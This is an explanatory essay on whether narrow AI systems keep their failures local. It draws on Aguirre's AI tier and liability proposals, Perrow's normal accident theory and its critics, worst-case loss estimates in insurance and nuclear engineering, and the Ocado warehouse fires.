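# Which narrow AI systems keep their failures local: worst-case loss, coupling, speed, control and reversibility

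## What narrow AI is and why its domain matters

Narrow artificial intelligence, or narrow AI, is AI that developers build and train for a fixed, limited set of tasks, such as playing chess, recognising faces or predicting how a protein folds. "Narrow" describes the range of tasks, not how well a system performs them. The best chess programs beat every human player, but they are still narrow because they can only play chess. General-purpose AI, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, handles many tasks that its developers never specifically trained it for.

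A narrow system's domain is the setting it works in, including the equipment, people and other systems that its outputs reach. A program that forecasts demand and allocates supply could use much the same mathematics to stock a warehouse or schedule a region's power stations. A bad forecast leaves some shelves empty in the warehouse, but it can contribute to a blackout in the power system. This difference matters for law because some proposals for restraining advanced AI would restrict narrow systems less.

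*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, argues that governments should stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He treats AGI as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). When he wrote the essay, he thought only humans combined all three at a high level. He wanted developers to build "Tool AI" instead of AGI, meaning systems that avoid that combination and remain under human control.

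In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* he gives each property a threshold and some test cases:

- A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots qualify. Image classifiers do not.
- Strong generality means a wide scope, success at tasks outside the system's deliberate training, and a significant ability to learn new ones. The language model GPT-4 qualifies, and self-driving cars do not.
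- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, qualifies. Apple's voice assistant Siri does not.

AlphaFold is therefore highly capable without being general, and a trading bot can be autonomous without being either general or especially clever.

### Safe harbours and risk tiers

Aguirre first applies the three properties to liability law, which he thinks legislatures can change faster than they can set up a regulator. Developers who create or operate a system strong in all three would face strict, joint and several liability. "Strict" means an injured person need not prove negligence. "Joint and several" means all the responsible parties are liable and must settle among themselves who pays what.

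Developers could qualify for a safe harbour, a return to ordinary fault-based liability, by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive. A weak system performs below human experts at its intended tasks. A narrow one is designed and trained specifically for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. A passive one can do very little without a person directly involved, even after modest modification. Any one of these properties is enough. A system also qualifies if it uses little computing power, is provably safe, or has expected harm that a risk analysis shows to be negligible. Credible estimates are enough to show low computing power. Every other route requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, which an agency or an accredited auditor must approve.

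Regulation would follow, in five tiers that mostly count how many of the properties a system has in strength.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One strong property | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; national authorities may have to approve a safety case |
| RT-2 | Two strong properties | Registration with a national authority | Safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent audits |
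| RT-3 | All three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the bound, plus requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Ban, until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

A system can qualify for a safe harbour from strict liability and still belong in a tier that requires regulatory oversight. A car that drives better than any person has high autonomy and intelligence, so it belongs in RT-2, which requires registration, a safety case and audits. But it is also narrow, so its maker is exempt from strict liability. Aguirre accepts this in *How to not build AGI*, the chapter that sets out the scheme, where he says self-driving cars would remain under the significant regulation they already face, without the enhanced liability.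 As the safe harbour is worded, a superhuman program for aiming a weapon would be exempt too, provided its range of tasks was fixed and limited enough.

### What the word "narrow" leaves out

In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter, Aguirre lists the "least problematic" kinds of AI system. One of his examples is an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. Another is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated leading human Go players, which he calls capable but narrow and very controllable. The same descriptions fit systems that could do more harm. A bot that trades on a stock exchange reads prices and submits bids much as an auction bot does, and can be just as simple. A controller that opens and closes valves in a chemical plant is autonomous, narrow and often quite simple. The auction bot is unproblematic largely because an auction lets its owner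 cap the money at stake, and AlphaGo is unproblematic because its moves only affect a board game.

In a footnote to *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre partly concedes that a system's domain matters. He writes that the scheme triggers scrutiny based on general capability, but that some especially risky uses should trigger more, and that an expert virology system, "even if narrow and passive, should probably go in a higher tier". Counting properties would put that system in RT-1 beside AlphaFold, because it has only one, intelligence. The reason to move it up is its domain, since someone could use its answers to make a pathogen. Aguirre treats virology as an exception and offers no rule for finding others.

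*Keep the Future Human* defines narrow AI by its tasks and also by its predictability. Under the second definition, a narrow system has predictable scope and behaviour but can have unpredictable results. A top chess program, for example, plays moves that no human could foresee, but it only plays chess. That limit is reassuring in chess, where an unforeseen result is just a strange move. But if a system controls switching in a power grid, an engineer who is certain that it will only ever issue switching commands still knows little about the damage an unforeseen command could do.

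The domain enters the scheme only indirectly, through the requirement that a system's complex actions be "real-world relevant" to count as autonomy. Go moves presumably fail that test, which would explain why a program that plays whole games unaided still counts among the least problematic. But the test is pass or fail, so while it separates Go from driving, it doesn't help decide whether a delivery robot on a pavement and a missile battery belong in the same category.

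This is partly because Aguirre built the framework for a different danger, the loss of human control over AI. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, reuse the three properties for the same purpose. They call AlphaFold and a robotic lawn mower easy to control, and judge that a future car better than any human driver would pose "a negligible loss-of-control risk due to low generality". That seems right, since a car will not copy itself to another computer or resist being switched off. But while low generality is good evidence against a takeover, it is weak evidence about accidents. A car can still kill its passengers, and a faulty software update could affect many cars at once.

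Aguirre does consider accidents. He writes that a tool is free only of *inherent* danger, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The RT-1 requirements depend on "risk and use", the RT-2 safety case has to put a bound on major harm, and he asks for a comprehensive risk assessment framework to support both. For systems that act autonomously, he wants a guarantee that limits their scope of action, stated as a probability with a reason to believe it. An earlier version of the tiers, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), compares the demand for numbers in the two-property tier with the risk studies used for nuclear power plants and drug approval. A conscientious regulator could fit every concern in the last few paragraphs into a safety case.

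Sorting systems by their own properties first can also be defended on practical grounds. A regulator can test a model for generality before anyone has decided where to use it, whereas the consequences of failure depend on the deployment. Sector regulators know the hazards in their own fields, so they may be better placed than an AI agency to judge those consequences.

Still, somebody has to decide which RT-1 systems need a safety case, since the table makes it only a possibility, and what the safety case must cover. Aguirre does not say which features of a domain should count. The developers of a warehouse router and a payment filter would receive the same instruction, to consider risk and use, although the two systems fail in very different ways. A regulator could borrow from other industries' official methods for grading hazards, but Aguirre does not choose among them.

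### The proposal in 2026

In June 2026, the *Keep the Future Human* website still included the 2025 safe harbours and tiers, with a notice that the essay gives Aguirre's opinions and not the institute's official position. His newer essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, argues for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, with liability, access limits and external guardrails, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. Purpose-built tools will often be narrow, so if anything this makes the question about domains more important.

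The Future of Life Institute itself went a little further in July 2026 with its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states that would make the developers of frontier AI, the most powerful models, strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines such harm as at least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It exempts any model that developers design and deploy exclusively for one well-defined task "within a constrained operational environment".

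Those last words come close to a condition on the domain, but the bill doesn't define them, and the one-page summary from the Future of Life Institute (2026) omits them, stating only that "Narrow, single-task tools are excluded." The omission could matter if a frontier developer trained a model solely to balance a regional power grid. The model would analyse and plan, which might satisfy the bill's requirement of ability in two areas of human cognition, and a large blackout would meet the definition of catastrophic harm. The developer would be exempt under the summary's wording, but under the bill's wording the answer would depend on whether a power grid is a constrained environment, and a court would have to decide what "constrained" means.

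### Domains, actuators and local failures

An actuator is whatever turns a system's output into a change in the world, such as a motor, a valve, a circuit breaker or a software interface that moves money. A system with no actuator can still do harm through people who act on its answers, as the virology example shows, so a domain includes those people. A failure is local if the damage stays within a known area and those affected can tolerate the loss. The consequence ceiling of a domain is the largest loss that a failure there can cause, given the physical, legal and organisational limits on it.

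A narrow system is containable if its failures stay local even when nobody foresaw them. Engineers can guard against each fault they expect, but containment also has to hold for the faults they don't expect, which is harder. If the worst-case loss is low, it holds automatically. Otherwise something has to stop the failure before the loss becomes large, perhaps a physical barrier, a delay, or a person with a switch and enough time to reach it.

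Five domains will serve as test cases:

- On a game board, a program such as AlphaGo chooses moves, and its worst move loses the game.
- In warehouse routing, software directs carts or robots around a building, where a fault can delay orders, damage stock or injure a worker.
- On a power grid, software forecasts demand or switches equipment in a network that has to keep supply and demand in balance continuously, so that trouble in one place alters the load in others.
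- In a payment system, software approves, blocks or routes transfers, and an error can hold up people's wages or send money to someone who will not return it.
- In a weapon, software may identify targets or fire at them, and a mistake can kill people and provoke an armed response.

All five systems can be equally narrow, but their domains differ in the largest loss they permit and in how their parts affect one another, the subject of the sociologist Charles Perrow's general theory of accidents. They also differ in how long people have to step in between a fault and the damage, how much the software can do without anyone's decision, and whether anyone can undo the result. In some domains, automated systems face rivals that react to them. In others, thousands of copies of one design can fail together, or a recommendation system can do large total harm even though the harm to each user is too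 small to notice. A system that is much better than people at its task raises a separate difficulty, because it may find ways of affecting its domain that its designers never considered.

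## Complexity and coupling: Perrow's theory of normal accidents

In 1979, after an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, Charles Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission investigating it. The commission put most of the blame on the plant's operators. Perrow thought the accident was caused by how the plant's parts affected one another, and that better training or equipment could never rule out a repeat. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams and weapons. It is still a common starting point for explaining why some failures stay small and others spread.

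### Four failures at Three Mile Island

The reactor heated water in a sealed primary circuit. That water passed its heat to a secondary circuit, which made steam for the turbine. On 28 March 1979 four things went wrong within thirteen seconds, as Piccard (2011) relates in *Book Review*, a detailed summary of Perrow's book:

1. The pumps in the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from some seals and triggered a false signal. The secondary circuit no longer carried heat away from the reactor.
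2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pushing water against closed valves. Maintenance workers had left the valves shut two days earlier, and a repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators.
3. Pressure rose in the primary circuit, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve then stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water drained out through it.
4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. The light only registered the signal telling the valve to close, not the valve's actual position.

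The reactor had shut down automatically, but its fuel kept producing heat from radioactive decay. The World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident* attributes the damage to this heat. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, although the operators could have closed a backup valve at any time if they had known the first one was open.

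Instead the operators made things worse. Emergency pumps were forcing water into the reactor, and a gauge showed that the pressuriser, a tank that absorbs shocks in the primary circuit, was filling up. A completely full pressuriser can lead to burst pipes, so the operators followed their training and cut the pumps back. No instrument measured the water level in the core. Perrow points out in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that they had to decide before they could tell what kind of accident they were in. He writes in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that over half the core melted, and that all of it might have if someone who arrived about two hours later had not seen the problem afresh.

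Perrow argues that the operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures alone. He calls this a system accident, or normal accident, in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. He distinguishes it from a component failure accident, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an expected sequence. "Normal" means that the possibility is built into the system, not that such accidents are frequent. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow estimated that a tenth of them described accidents rather than minor incidents. He thought perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of those accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

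### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow traces system accidents to two properties. The first, interactive complexity, is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect. It depends less on the number of parts than on how they connect. An assembly line can have many parts, but a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, so Perrow calls its interactions linear. A chemical plant, by contrast, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another. If the heat exchanger between them fails, both stages go wrong at once, and the operators see the symptoms of both mixed together.

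*Accidents, Normal* lists the marks of each kind:

| Feature | Complex interactions | Linear interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Unrelated parts sit close together | Parts are spread out |
| Connections | One part serves several functions, so its failure disrupts them all | Each connection has one purpose |
| Subsystems | Interconnected | Separate |
| Substitutes | Limited | Easy to find |
| Feedback loops | Many | Few |
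| Controls | Numerous, and they affect one another | Single-purpose and separate |
| Information | Indirect, so operators must infer what is happening | Direct |
| Understanding of the process | Limited | Extensive |

A tightly coupled system lacks slack and substitutes, so a change in one part quickly forces changes in others. Its steps cannot be delayed, they run in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. A chemical reaction, for instance, proceeds at its own pace whether or not the operators are ready. A university is loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class, students can take many courses in a different order, and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision.

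For containment, the most important difference between tightly and loosely coupled systems is probably where their safeguards come from. A tightly coupled system has only the buffers and substitutes its designers built in, whereas people can often improvise them in a loosely coupled system. Slack is therefore very useful for keeping unforeseen failures local.

Complexity and tight coupling do the most damage together, because operators take longer to understand what is going wrong and have less time to respond. Perrow argues that the two also call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling favours central control, since a fast process with a fixed sequence leaves no room for local experiments. In a complex system, the people nearest the equipment need discretion, because they may be the only ones able to understand an unusual combination of small faults. Perrow doubts that any organisation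 can provide both, which is a large part of why he did not expect better management to solve the problem.

### Where Perrow placed different industries

Perrow placed industries on a chart with two axes, interactions from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight. Nuclear plants are in the complex, tightly coupled corner. Dams are tightly coupled but linear, so when part of a dam fails, people can understand what is happening even if they cannot stop it. Universities are complex and loosely coupled, while most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled.

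Perrow rated power grids as tightly coupled but only moderately complex, which sets them apart from nuclear plants. The coupling is tight because supply has to match demand continuously and, as Brown (2018) explains in *Keeping the Lights On*, storing electricity was rarely worth the cost. There is some slack, since a hydroelectric station can often stand in for a coal plant. Moderate complexity offers only limited reassurance, though, because engineers may understand a grid failure fully and still be unable to act before it reaches the next region. A later section describes mathematical models of such cascades.

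### Catastrophic potential and the lesson of Bhopal

Perrow treats catastrophic potential as a separate property from complexity and coupling. He defines it as the ability to kill hundreds of people at once, or to shorten or cripple the lives of thousands more. Universities, for example, are highly complex, but a timetabling error does not kill anyone. The consequence ceiling described in the previous section is similar but also covers financial and other losses.

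His policy advice uses a different chart, which sets catastrophic potential against the cost of the alternatives. Piccard describes three groups:

- **Abandon:** nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which Perrow thought had enormous catastrophic potential and affordable alternatives.
- **Restrict:** some marine transport and research on DNA, where the benefits justify some risk but considerable effort could reduce it.
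- **Tolerate and improve:** chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

Chemical plants are a surprising entry in the last group, because Perrow considers them complex, tightly coupled and capable of killing many people. He presumably tolerates them because the alternatives would cost so much. A regulator who used only his complexity and coupling chart would therefore be stricter with chemical plants than he was. His measure of catastrophic potential also includes ordinary component failures, so a technology can be restricted even if it is not prone to system accidents.

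In December 1984, the year the book came out, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic gas. Perrow puts the deaths at between 4,000 and 10,000. He does not count the disaster as a system accident, the kind he had been warning about, because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. He was more struck by how rare such disasters were. Hundreds of chemical plants with the same potential had run for decades without a disaster like Bhopal.

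Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* that a catastrophe needs several conditions to coincide. A large quantity of something toxic or explosive has to be present, and the wind has to blow the wrong way or a spark has to set it off. People have to live nearby in houses that let the gas in, with no warning or knowledge of the danger, and the plant's emergency response has to fall short. If any one of these conditions is missing, the accident may stay small. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad if the other conditions had been present. The explosion that devastated a chemical plant at Flixborough, England, in 1974 happened on a Saturday, when few people were at work.

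A long run of harmless failures is therefore weak evidence that a domain cannot produce a disaster. By the same reasoning, designers have more places to intervene. Moving homes away from a chemical plant lowers the number of people a leak can kill, even though the plant stays just as complex.

### Organisations with good safety records

Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts replied to Perrow's pessimism. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations but have long records of safety. Their cases included two US aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, firefighting teams and the management of an electricity grid. They attributed the good records to technical expertise, a high priority on safety, constant attention to small problems, and a willingness to let experienced front-line staff depart from the rules in a crisis.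 If they were right, an organisation with these qualities could run a complex and tightly coupled system safely.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that most of the engineered systems in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it. They divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, limited and controlled the handovers between them, and reserved different parts of the sky for different kinds of traffic. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes harm. Aircraft carriers were studied in peacetime, when they could delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere.

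Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that La Porte's description is evidence against calling these systems complex. La Porte and a co-author wrote that the staff had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", whereas Perrow's complexity consists of interactions that nobody fully understands. Roberts counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues also object to this test, because almost any hazardous business that the authorities allow to stay open would pass it.

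The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found that Perrow's fitted better. But Leveson and colleagues note that readers can take his near misses as proof either of luck or that the safeguards worked. In *Debates and politics in safety science* (2021), Haavik was still looking for a way to move beyond the standard comparison between the two schools.

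Leveson seems to be right, at least about air traffic control, and Perrow partly agrees with her. He writes that the system was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes became feasible. This supports his view that coupling matters but weakens his view that little can be done about it. How far this applies to other domains depends on whether they have an equivalent of keeping aircraft apart. A payment company can hold a suspicious transfer overnight, but a grid operator has no comparable way to delay demand for electricity.

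### Objections to the theory

Leveson and colleagues also argue that the chart predicts badly. Nuclear weapons and commercial aircraft are in its complex, tightly coupled quadrant, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely. Manufacturing and mining are in safer places on the chart, but mining has historically been very dangerous, and so are many refineries and chemical plants.

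This is less damaging to the theory than it looks. Perrow lists chemical plants separately from most manufacturing and counts them among the complex and tightly coupled systems. He also says that accidents in mining are mostly component failures, which his theory was never meant to predict. The weakness of this defence is that someone has to decide which accidents count as system accidents, and a defender of the theory could always sort them to fit. Perrow saw a similar risk in his chart. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reproduce, he admits that he may have placed industries on it partly by how often they had system accidents, and says that a proper test would need more rigorous concepts and new cases. He later welcomed a study of petrochemical plants that measured complexity and coupling and, in his judgement, supported his theory.

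Their more useful criticism is that Perrow gives a whole industry one position on the chart, although engineers can build a reactor or a spacecraft with more or less coupling. Leveson and colleagues would instead classify systems by their actual design and compare only those with similar hazards, since a teddy bear factory could be as complex as a refinery without being able to explode. A law that declared all payment systems safe, or all grid software dangerous, would also wrongly judge an industry instead of a design. The domain still matters because it determines the hazard and some of the physics, but it doesn't determine how tightly a particular installation connects its parts.

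Safety engineers have often relied on redundancy, or adding backups. Perrow warned that every backup adds complexity and can encourage people to take more risks. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added as a safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Leveson and colleagues accept the warning but say Perrow treats redundancy as the only remedy. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify the design, loosen the connections between parts, or limit the damage without knowing its cause, as lifeboats do.

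That charge is too strong for his later work. *Accidents, Normal* recommends redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled, and Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recommends modules that keep a failure in one part from cascading through the rest. He differs from Leveson mostly in how often he expects such redesigns to happen. He thinks that efficiency and profit push companies away from them, and that existing nuclear plants cannot be made modular.

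The sociologist Andrew Hopkins is a harsher critic. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he objects that the theory covers a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too poorly defined to show which accidents it covers, and that it has little relevance to policy. In *Issues in safety science*, he goes further and says that the theory fails to explain any real accident. He is equally critical of the rival school because he finds it impossible to identify a real high-reliability organisation on which to test its ideas.

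Perrow's own verdicts partly support Hopkins. Besides Bhopal, he does not count Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill or Fukushima as normal accidents, and blames them all on avoidable mistakes or bad management. Even Three Mile Island is a doubtful example. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactors' manufacturer, wrote memos urging the company to alert its customers, but it did so only after Three Mile Island.

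Perrow tells this story himself. He replies that warnings stand out only in hindsight, and that the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant within months. But it is hard to call an interaction unforeseeable when engineers had described it in writing. Perrow can still make the narrower claim that the people in the control room could not work out what was happening in time. That may be enough for judging whether a failure will stay local.

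The theory is also hard to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no clean record, however long, rules out a future normal accident, and that whether one has occurred can depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. So the theory works better as a checklist of dangerous features than as a forecast of which industries will have accidents.

### Applying the theory to AI

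Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, added AI to Perrow's chart. They judged the systems of the time complex but loosely coupled. Their example of growing complexity is machine translation. Older programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check the result of each, whereas a modern neural network does the whole job without such checkpoints. They considered the coupling loose because developers rarely connected models to one another, but they expected future AI to be both complex and tightly coupled. Connecting models to each other and to outside tools has since become routine.

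They also add two properties. One is availability, since almost anyone can obtain an AI model but few can build a reactor. The other is incompleteness, because a model is accurate only up to a point and may do worse in unfamiliar conditions. To loosen coupling, they suggest confirmation screens. For example, if a carmaker let a language model operate a self-driving car, the car could ask the user to approve each operation. The user could approve a change of destination this way, but would rarely have time to approve an emergency stop.

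Much of their case for complexity is about the model's internals, such as the 175 billion adjustable numbers in the language model GPT-3, but Perrow was concerned with interactions among equipment, people and procedures. A neural network that plays Go can be as hard to interpret as one that switches power lines, so opacity does not distinguish safe domains from dangerous ones. Their examples of connections are more helpful. A voice assistant that misunderstands a child does little harm until someone links it to a credit card, and children have used Amazon's Alexa to order toys without their parents' knowledge.

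*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Perrow's theory to decide how to manage a risk. The paper considers traditional risk management suitable if harm would follow a linear path. If harm could arise from feedback loops and cascades, it recommends methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which comes from Leveson's school of safety engineering and examines how a whole system controls its hazards. Its example of a cascade is a highly optimised global supply chain, in which a minor disruption could cause a collapse. The same concern applies to warehouse software. A single warehouse with spare stock is loosely coupled, but a company could use the same software to remove the spare stock from hundreds of warehouses.

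In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) side with Perrow's critics on whether disasters are foreseeable. They argue that people knew of the hazards before disasters such as Three Mile Island, Bhopal and *Challenger*, and organisations failed to act. But they share his view that safety is a property of the whole system, and conclude that a model's good test scores cannot establish that the system is safe. In one of their cases, the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had performed well in a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Although the subsystem had a narrow job in both aircraft, its good record in the tanker was poor evidence about its safety in the airliner.

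*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment to describe the relevant interactions. For a program that forecasts electricity demand, this would include checking whether the control room's displays and the automatic instructions to power stations rely on the same forecast. If they do, one bad forecast could make the instructions wrong and also hide the mistake from the operators, much as the valve light hid the fault in 1979.

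## The largest loss a domain permits

Complexity and coupling help determine how far a failure spreads, but not how much there is to lose. A regulator also needs some idea of the domain's consequence ceiling, the largest loss that a failure there could cause. "Consequence ceiling" is not an established technical term, but insurers and nuclear engineers have long had to define their own worst cases.

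### Worst cases in insurance and nuclear engineering

An insurer that covers a warehouse against fire wants to know how much it might have to pay. Korn (2018), in *6 Fire Loss Scenarios to Review Before It's Too Late*, lists the estimates that underwriters use. Three of them differ mainly in how much of the fire protection still works:

- Normal loss expectancy assumes that all of it works as intended.
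- Probable maximum loss assumes some impairment, normally to a single sprinkler system, for example because someone has closed a valve.
- Maximum foreseeable loss assumes that the sprinklers fail, the fire brigade never arrives and the building is as full of combustible material as it ever gets. The fire stops only at a substantial firewall or a wide gap, or when it runs out of fuel.

For property, maximum foreseeable loss is the closest established equivalent of a consequence ceiling, because it assumes no benefit from equipment that has to work during the incident. The gap between it and the normal loss expectancy therefore indicates how much the owner relies on such equipment. A wooden building without sprinklers may have no gap, since Korn notes that all three estimates can equal the full value of the property.

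The assumption that the sprinklers fail is plausible. In June 2026 a fire destroyed a million-square-foot medical supplies warehouse in Tracy, California. Firefighters found little or no water in the sprinklers or the hydrants on the site, according to the Associated Press' *Officials say sprinklers at California medical equipment warehouse didn't work during blaze* (2026).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "design-basis accident" as a postulated accident that a nuclear plant must be able to withstand without losing the systems that protect public health and safety (*Design-basis accident*). The international definition in Electropedia's *design basis accident* (2014) adds that fuel damage and radioactive releases stay within authorised limits.

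A design-basis accident marks how severe an accident the safeguards should be able to handle, but worse ones can still happen. NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* describes these as possible sequences that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. The earthquake and tsunami that struck the Fukushima plant in 2011 fell outside its design basis, according to Wikipedia's *Design-basis event*. If the maker of a grid controller showed that it could cope with every accident in its design basis, that would be useful, but it would not establish how bad a blackout could get.

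A ceiling on losses is only useful if it excludes very remote events. Korn's definition of maximum foreseeable loss, for example, excludes a plane crashing into the building. Without some exclusion of this kind, every domain, even Go, would have much the same ceiling, because a plane could crash anywhere. Someone has to judge which events are too remote to count, and that judgement can be wrong, as it was at Fukushima.

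### What limits the loss

People may call a domain's losses limited because of its structure, how much it physically contains, or its safeguards, or because nothing very bad has happened there yet, but these reasons are not equally good.

Structure is the most dependable limit. A Go program can do nothing worse than lose the game, and nobody has to maintain this limit or remember to switch it on. People can remove it, though, by connecting the program to something new. If the owner bets on the game, a bad move can cost money. If a robot arm moves the pieces, it can injure someone, as a chess robot once injured a child.

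The loss from a warehouse fire is physically limited by what is there to burn. The owner can work out much of this limit from the company's accounts, and can lower it by dividing the stock among several buildings. But an estimate based on the accounts can easily be too low, because they leave out the houses next door and the customers who depend on the company's goods. The Tracy warehouse supplied hospitals in the area, so an estimate of its largest possible loss should include any harm to patients from a shortage.

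Safeguards such as sprinklers, alarms and approval steps often keep losses small, but when they fail, the loss is limited only by how the system is built and how much there is to lose. A company worried that its payment software will send money to the wrong people could program it to send no more than £10,000 a day, but a fault that misdirects payments might also disable that limit. If the company instead keeps only £10,000 in the account and has no overdraft, the software cannot send more than that, whatever goes wrong.

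Some safeguards deserve more credit than others. Insurers count firewalls and empty space even when estimating the maximum foreseeable loss, presumably because these need nobody to operate them. Similarly, the definition of a design-basis fire that Wikipedia quotes requires analysts to assume that automatic and manual firefighting fail, except for safety equipment specifically designed to keep working throughout the fire.

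A record of small losses does not by itself limit future losses. Before the Bhopal disaster, hundreds of chemical plants could have said something like "We have never lost more than £1 million."

### The Andover fire

Ocado, a British online grocer and technology company, stores groceries in large grids, and robots travel across the top to collect them. The software that directs the robots is an example of narrow AI. At Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, a machine-learning system schedules robots that pass one another at 8 metres per second with less than 10 millimetres to spare, according to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*.

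An earlier warehouse in Andover, Hampshire, burned down in February 2019. It had two grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, and Ocado had not designed either for people to enter. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs the night from the company's security cameras:

1. At 01:41 on 5 February, electricity arced while a robot was charging and started a fire.
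2. The detection system, which sampled the air for signs of fire, did not work as designed. An engineer saw the fire at 02:15.
3. Ocado's engineers tried to deal with it themselves and did not call the fire service.
4. The sprinklers came on at 02:26. Staff then turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly.
5. When staff realised that the fire was still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and called the emergency services, about an hour after the fire began.

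An electrical fault, not a routing error, started the fire at Ocado's Andover warehouse. The fault was in a battery charging unit and set fire to the plastic lid of a robot (BBC, *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*).

Ocado thought firefighters had contained the fire at its Andover fulfilment centre in one corner of a grid, but it spread on the second night and part of the roof collapsed, as the company told investors in *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019). Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked at the site over four days but could not save the building. The fire authority's second report, *Presentation* (2019), lists the late call and the switching-off of the sprinklers as contributory factors. It concludes that, given those factors, no firefighting method could have prevented a total loss.

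Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2020) put the cost of the fire at £111.8 million before insurance, including written-off assets. Most of that was physical loss. Property and equipment with a book value of £96.9 million and stock worth £5.5 million burned or became worthless, according to Logistics Matters' *Ocado sees losses balloon due to Andover fire*. The fire therefore caused the largest property loss the domain permitted.

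The fire's harm to people fell short of the worst case. The warehouse held a three-tonne cylinder of ammonia, a toxic gas used as a refrigerant, and officials feared it would explode. They moved about 100 residents out and set up a 500-metre exclusion zone. They were also prepared to evacuate some homes 1.6 kilometres away, depending on the wind, as BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire* reported. Four firefighters needed treatment for minor smoke inhalation, and nobody else was hurt. An insurer's estimate for the building alone would have been about right for the financial loss but would have left out the risk to people living nearby.

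The fire service called the fire unprecedented in the United Kingdom because no British warehouse of this type had burned before. An estimate of the largest possible loss based on the British record of such buildings would have been close to zero.

### The Erith fire

On 16 July 2021 three robots collided on the grid at Erith and started a fire. Staff evacuated the building, the sprinklers worked, nobody was injured and the fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021).

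Ocado credits the fire measures it introduced after Andover, which included adding smoke detectors close to the equipment, fitting heat sensors and removing the plastic lids from its robots. The company has an interest in saying that its measures worked, and the two fires started differently in different buildings, so they are not a controlled comparison. But the explanation is plausible, because at Andover the detectors had failed and a lid had been the first thing to burn.

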